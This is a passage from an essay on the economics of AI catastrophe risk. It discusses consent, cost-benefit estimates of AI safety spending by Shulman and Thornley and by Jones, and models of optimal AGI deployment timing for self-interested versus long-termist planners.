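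Consent would be hard to obtain even if developers tried. Voters would need a credible estimate of the probability of catastrophe, and experts disagree widely about it. Children, who have the most years at stake, couldn't take part, and neither could anyone not yet born. A majority of living adults can accept a risk to themselves, but their agreement doesn't settle whether they may also risk ending humanity's future.

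### What self-interest already justifies

Much of the case for making AI safer doesn't depend on future generations. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* (2025), Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley argue that democratic governments can't base policy on the welfare of all possible future people, because that would justify extreme sacrifices by current citizens. They propose ordinary cost-benefit analysis instead, and estimate that the United States could reduce the risk of catastrophe over a decade by at least 0.1 percentage points for less than $400 billion.

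If the catastrophe would kill all of the roughly 335 million Americans, a reduction of that size saves 335,000 expected lives. Those lives are worth over $3 trillion at $10 million each, the figure Jones used in his work on growth. The estimate of how much risk the money would remove is the weak point, since nobody can check it directly, but the spending would still pay for itself if it removed an eighth as much.

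Jones makes a similar argument in his 2025 paper on AI safety spending. He estimates that the United States gave up about 4% of GDP during the Covid-19 pandemic to address a mortality risk of around 0.3%. If a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year's GDP per head. Spread over 20 years, that could justify spending about 5% of GDP a year on AI safety, if the spending were effective enough. In most of the cases he models, optimal spending is at least 1% of GDP a year, even when he gives later generations no weight.

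The long lifespans that make people willing to gamble on AI also make safety more valuable to them. For someone who could live another 1,400 years, cutting the probability of catastrophe at deployment by one percentage point adds 14 years to life expectancy. With a 50% starting risk, doubling the rate of safety progress from 10% to 20% a year would raise life expectancy from about 910 years to 1,060. It would also bring the best deployment date forward from 9.4 years to 7.3 and cut the risk at deployment from 19% to 10%. Faster safety research is therefore good for both the living and later generations.

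By contrast, if a one-off improvement in safety halved the starting risk from 50% to 25%, self-interested people would deploy after 2.8 years instead of 9.4, at the same 19% risk. Deployment would come sooner, but humanity's chance of surviving it wouldn't improve. Binder warned of this in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, concluding that spreading safety techniques "may not always reduce existential risk" if selfish actors control deployment.

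Shulman and Thornley think that cost-benefit analysis would reduce existential risk by almost as much as a policy devoted to the long-term future. That may be true of safety spending, since either policy would fund the most effective projects, but it is not true of the deployment date. If deploying now carries a 50% risk, and that risk falls by 10% a year, a planner who counts only people now alive would deploy after about 15 years with realistic death rates, when the risk is about 10%. A planner who gives overwhelming weight to later generations, and faces a 0.1% yearly risk of extinction from other causes, would wait nearly 38 years, until the risk from deploying is just under 1%.
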